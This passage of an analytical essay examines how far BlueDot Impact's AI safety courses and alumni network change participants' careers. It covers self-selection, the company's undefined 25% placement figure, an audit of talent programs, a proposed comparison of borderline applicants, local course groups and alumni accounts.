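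It could be wrong in either direction. Some of the 20 might have changed careers without the course. Anyone who applies for a course on AI alignment has some interest in the subject, whatever they write about their career plans, and AI attracted far more attention after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But some of the 85 might have given up on their plans without the course, and BlueDot counts none of them. BlueDot was also judging its own course, and it didn't report how many alumni answered the survey.

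BlueDot also had no reliable record in 2022 of who came to the sessions or did the reading, so the 123 may include people who accepted a place, attended two sessions and entered the field on their own.

We learn even less about the network from this study. It covers everything that happened to these people over two years, so it can't separate the effect of the reading from that of a discussion, a Slack message or an introduction. BlueDot also had little time in 2022 to run events or give tailored support to the keenest participants. Any results the course achieved that year came with much less of a network than alumni have now.

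### The 25% claim

On its homepage in November 2026, BlueDot Impact claimed that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It doesn't define an impactful role, explain who counts as a graduate or describe how it arrived at the figure.

The definition of a graduate could matter a lot. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project. If only people who submit a project count as graduates, 25% of graduates is one in eight participants. We also don't know whether BlueDot leaves out people who already worked in the field when they applied, as 18 people did in 2022.

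The claim can hardly be true of all alumni if it refers to full-time AI safety jobs, because a quarter of alumni would be about as many people as work in the whole field. BlueDot is probably either using a broader definition, which might include biosecurity, government posts and fellowships, or counting only alumni of some of its courses.

In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact said that around 1,000 of the more than 5,000 people it had trained were in high-impact jobs. That is about 20%, but BlueDot again did not explain how it reached the number. Another 2025 advertisement listed placing 1,000 people as a goal, and it is unclear whether BlueDot had already reached the goal or was aiming for 1,000 more.

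This lack of detail is common in the field. In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in AI safety training audited 17 talent programs, including BlueDot. None had published a comparison between participants and similar people who did not take part, which would show what might have happened to participants' careers anyway. None had set its measures of success before a cohort began. Two had published their survey response rate, and one the full cost of each successful outcome. The auditor criticised BlueDot's 25% figure in particular for having no definition, denominator or method, even though BlueDot had raised tens of millions of dollars.

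The criticism is fair for the 25% figure, but less so for the 2022 study of 342 people, which had a clear denominator and an explanation of how staff counted. BlueDot has been less open about the thousands of people who came later.

According to Jones, BlueDot would ideally measure how much its graduates improve the world, but this is "very difficult", and it is slow because many of them need further training before they can contribute much. This is part of the reason the team tracked attendance, ratings and projects instead. Tracking these is a sensible way to improve a course. But it is much easier to find out whether graduates have jobs in AI safety than whether those jobs do any good, and BlueDot has already checked graduates' jobs once.

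### Comparing graduates with people who just missed out

Self-selection is the main difficulty in measuring the effect of any such program. People apply to BlueDot because they are already interested in AI safety, and BlueDot admits the applicants who seem most likely to contribute. Alumni would therefore do fairly well even if the course and the network had no effect. Bernardi wrote in 2024 that, for this reason, organisers would never know which steps people took because of a course.

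High figures from other programs have the same weakness. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* compiled profiles of over 600 people who had completed one of nine fellowships, and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. But fellowships choose people who are already committed. The essay includes an appeal for help analysing the counterfactual effect.

Bernardi may have been too pessimistic. The 2026 auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design, which would compare applicants who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly missed out. The difference between applicants just above and just below the cut-off is mostly luck, so any large gap between the two groups' later careers is probably due to the program. The auditor suggested counting how many people in each group were working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, which is usually visible on LinkedIn.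 Programs would need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their data this way.

Many programs admit only 12 to 60 people at a time, too few for such a comparison. BlueDot could probably find enough people by combining a year or two of courses. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of six percentage points, the size it estimated for 2022, it would need at least 300 people on each side of the cut-off, and perhaps 1,000 or more if many of them would enter the field anyway.

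The rejected applicants can still read BlueDot's materials online, go to open meetups and apply again, and a BlueDot employee has said that people often get in on their third or fourth attempt. This exposure would narrow the gap between the groups and make BlueDot look less effective than it is.

Another objection from readers of the audit was that a few outstanding people may produce most of a program's value, and a comparison of borderline applicants leaves them out. The auditor replied that outstanding people are also the most likely to succeed without help. It is hard to say who is right, but comparing borderline applicants would at least help BlueDot decide whether to admit more people.

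A MATS employee argued that the program's main aim was to get people into the field quickly, since AGI might be only a few years away. That aim is reasonable, and the same comparison could show whether MATS achieves it by measuring how much sooner admitted applicants found a job. The employee added that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also BlueDot's biggest funder, had evaluated MATS in detail without publishing the results, and had probably done the same for its other large grantees. If so, the funder may know much more about BlueDot's effect than the public does. Another program, ML4Good, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment.

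Even a good comparison of accepted and rejected applicants would test the course and the network together, because rejected applicants miss both. To test the network alone without denying anyone a place on a course, BlueDot could randomly choose which alumni to invite first to a networking session, then check whether they found more collaborators or jobs than those still waiting.

### Does the field need more junior people?

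An alumnus who gets a research job may only be displacing an equally good candidate, which would not enlarge the field. Weronika Żurek's review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* predicts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about as many as BlueDot thought were working full-time in the whole field a year earlier. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. More graduates of introductory courses won't solve that shortage for years, and in the meantime they add to the number of applicants.

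Erwan nevertheless argued in October 2026 that talent was the bottleneck for AI safety. Both views can be right if the field is short of particular kinds of people. BlueDot Impact has called generalists the "biggest talent bottleneck". It also asked more than ten AI safety organisations what they needed most. The answer, according to the title of a post listed in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026), was "people who can hit the ground running".

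BlueDot is therefore probably most useful when it attracts people with experience from elsewhere. Milos Borenovic, for example, has a doctorate in electrical engineering and stepped down as a chief executive to work on AI safety. He entered the field through BlueDot's courses and is now chief product officer at Lucid Computing, which works on transparency in the hardware that runs AI. BlueDot chose him as a guest for its own podcast, *BlueDot Stories*, so we can't tell from his case how common such moves are.

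According to Jones, BlueDot spent £228 on LinkedIn adverts in 2024 for each accepted application they produced. That is about half of what the entire course cost per student in 2022. The adverts could still be a good use of money, because they reach people who don't already follow AI safety and are less likely to have found the field by themselves.

### Local groups as an alternative

People who want to start a local AI safety course often hear that they should send everyone to BlueDot instead. *Why not just send people to Bluedot?* (2025) argues that this advice does harm. Its author had organised city and national groups, and so had a stake, but agreed that most people should still go to BlueDot unless there was a good group nearby. The author objected to funders and experienced organisers who treated BlueDot's existence as a reason not to build anything else.

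In March 2025 BlueDot was accepting 47% of applicants to its governance course, 28% to its alignment course and 27% to a course on the economics of advanced AI. Only its five-day introductory course accepted more than half, at roughly 60 to 70%. According to the essay, a BlueDot employee said that some rejected applicants had later seemed exciting in conversation, and that they had often been rejected because they were bad at written applications. A local course can take such people straight away. One such course, run from Hungary, attracted people from around the world who had missed BlueDot's deadline or failed to get in.

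Local organisers also know whom a newcomer should meet. The essay gives the example of Brussels, where at the time no one had the job of helping new people into AI policy. BlueDot's Brussels meetups have since filled some of this gap, but a host who runs an occasional evening can't do as much as someone paid to advise people full-time.

Running a group also benefits the organisers. In Christchurch, New Zealand, students ran an eight-week course using BlueDot's materials, with about nine people attending each week. The organiser spent about 150 hours on it and, in *I made an AI safety fellowship*, called it the highest-impact thing they had done all year.

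Some local groups have grown into larger organisations. ML4Good came out of a group at a French university, Pivotal began in Switzerland, and BlueDot grew out of a group in Cambridge. Most local groups presumably never founded anything. Still, BlueDot's own history is some evidence against the view that one central provider is enough.

Erwan replied that he agreed with much of the essay. He thought it was a mistake to avoid a project because someone else was already doing it, and described BlueDot as "still a tiny 6-person team". He would even welcome a rival, arguing that competing with each other had improved both Adidas and Puma.

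Other readers were less convinced. One researcher wrote that AI safety, apart from governance, "isn't at all a local problem", and that people should fill gaps in the field rather than copy an existing organisation in a new place. Another, who had run a group in Australia and New Zealand and facilitated for BlueDot, expected local groups to compete best at top universities and in cities such as San Francisco and Brussels.

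The main argument for a central provider is scale. BlueDot Impact can recruit from anywhere and spread the cost of its software and curriculum over thousands of people. The logistics of its 2022 course took one employee three months of full-time work, but by 2024 running a course took only about a fifth of one person's time. Few local groups could match that, although volunteer-run courses can cost very little. One volunteer project, AIS Collab, had served about 400 participants for the price of a Zoom account, not counting the value of the volunteers' time.

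BlueDot Impact estimated that, in 2022, six in every hundred participants joined AI safety because of a course. At that rate, reaching its target of 100,000 AI safety workers would take more than 1.6 million participants, well over a hundred times as many as it has trained so far.

In its plan for 2024, BlueDot Impact estimated that over 100 local groups were using its curricula. A recent example is AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which runs from 23 November to 21 December 2026. Ten to twelve people meet in person for three hours every Monday evening, in English or French as needed. The course uses BlueDot's readings, but the Montréal group chose the participants and has its own Slack workspace, events and newsletter. Participants can easily keep meeting after the course, which is harder for a BlueDot cohort spread across several countries.

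The Montréal course is not an official BlueDot cohort. BlueDot Impact gives access to its Slack workspace, certificates and career support only to people it admits. Local versions could therefore provide another rough test of the network, since their participants study much the same material without joining BlueDot's community, though the two groups would also differ in other ways. BlueDot asks local organisers how their courses went, but not what jobs participants found later.

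### What alumni say

In the clearest example of the network working, from a testimonial published by BlueDot Impact, two participants from different cohorts met through Slack, did a project together and planned to collaborate again on AI governance research. Another participant had one-to-one conversations with people from the course and later met some of them at conferences. BlueDot chose which comments to publish, but they describe contacts that a cohort alone would not have provided.

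Jones reports that participants in the June 2024 alignment course also valued networking, though they mainly meant their cohort discussions. BlueDot ran coworking events during the course, but so few people signed up that it decided not to repeat them in that form.

In accounts that BlueDot did not select, people tend to praise the course more than the community. *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a post by a software engineer, says that they enjoyed the discussions, that the schedule helped during a busy few weeks, and that the course led them to start a project on the inner workings of neural networks. The post doesn't mention Slack or alumni events. In an older forum thread started by Clifford, participants said they had gained vocabulary, confidence and a reason to do the reading. One had become much more motivated to work on AI safety, but found it hard to tell how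 much of this was due to the course and how much to recent events.

The most critical account is *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, by a microbiologist in Nigeria. The microbiologist liked the course and used it to develop a plan for detecting outbreaks with a mobile laboratory in areas without wastewater monitoring, but no one in biosecurity had shown interest in the plan. When a reader asked what people would miss by studying alone, the microbiologist recommended joining a cohort, but was "still exploring how useful the community is" and felt it was biased towards certain people and places.

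One person's experience can't establish a bias, and the experts may have had good reasons to turn down the idea. The complaint about places fits BlueDot's March 2026 calendar, which had no in-person events in Africa. Someone in Nigeria might find more useful contacts through the *APEx Programme*, a free course that draws partly on BlueDot's materials and focuses on what people can contribute from Nigeria and the rest of Africa.
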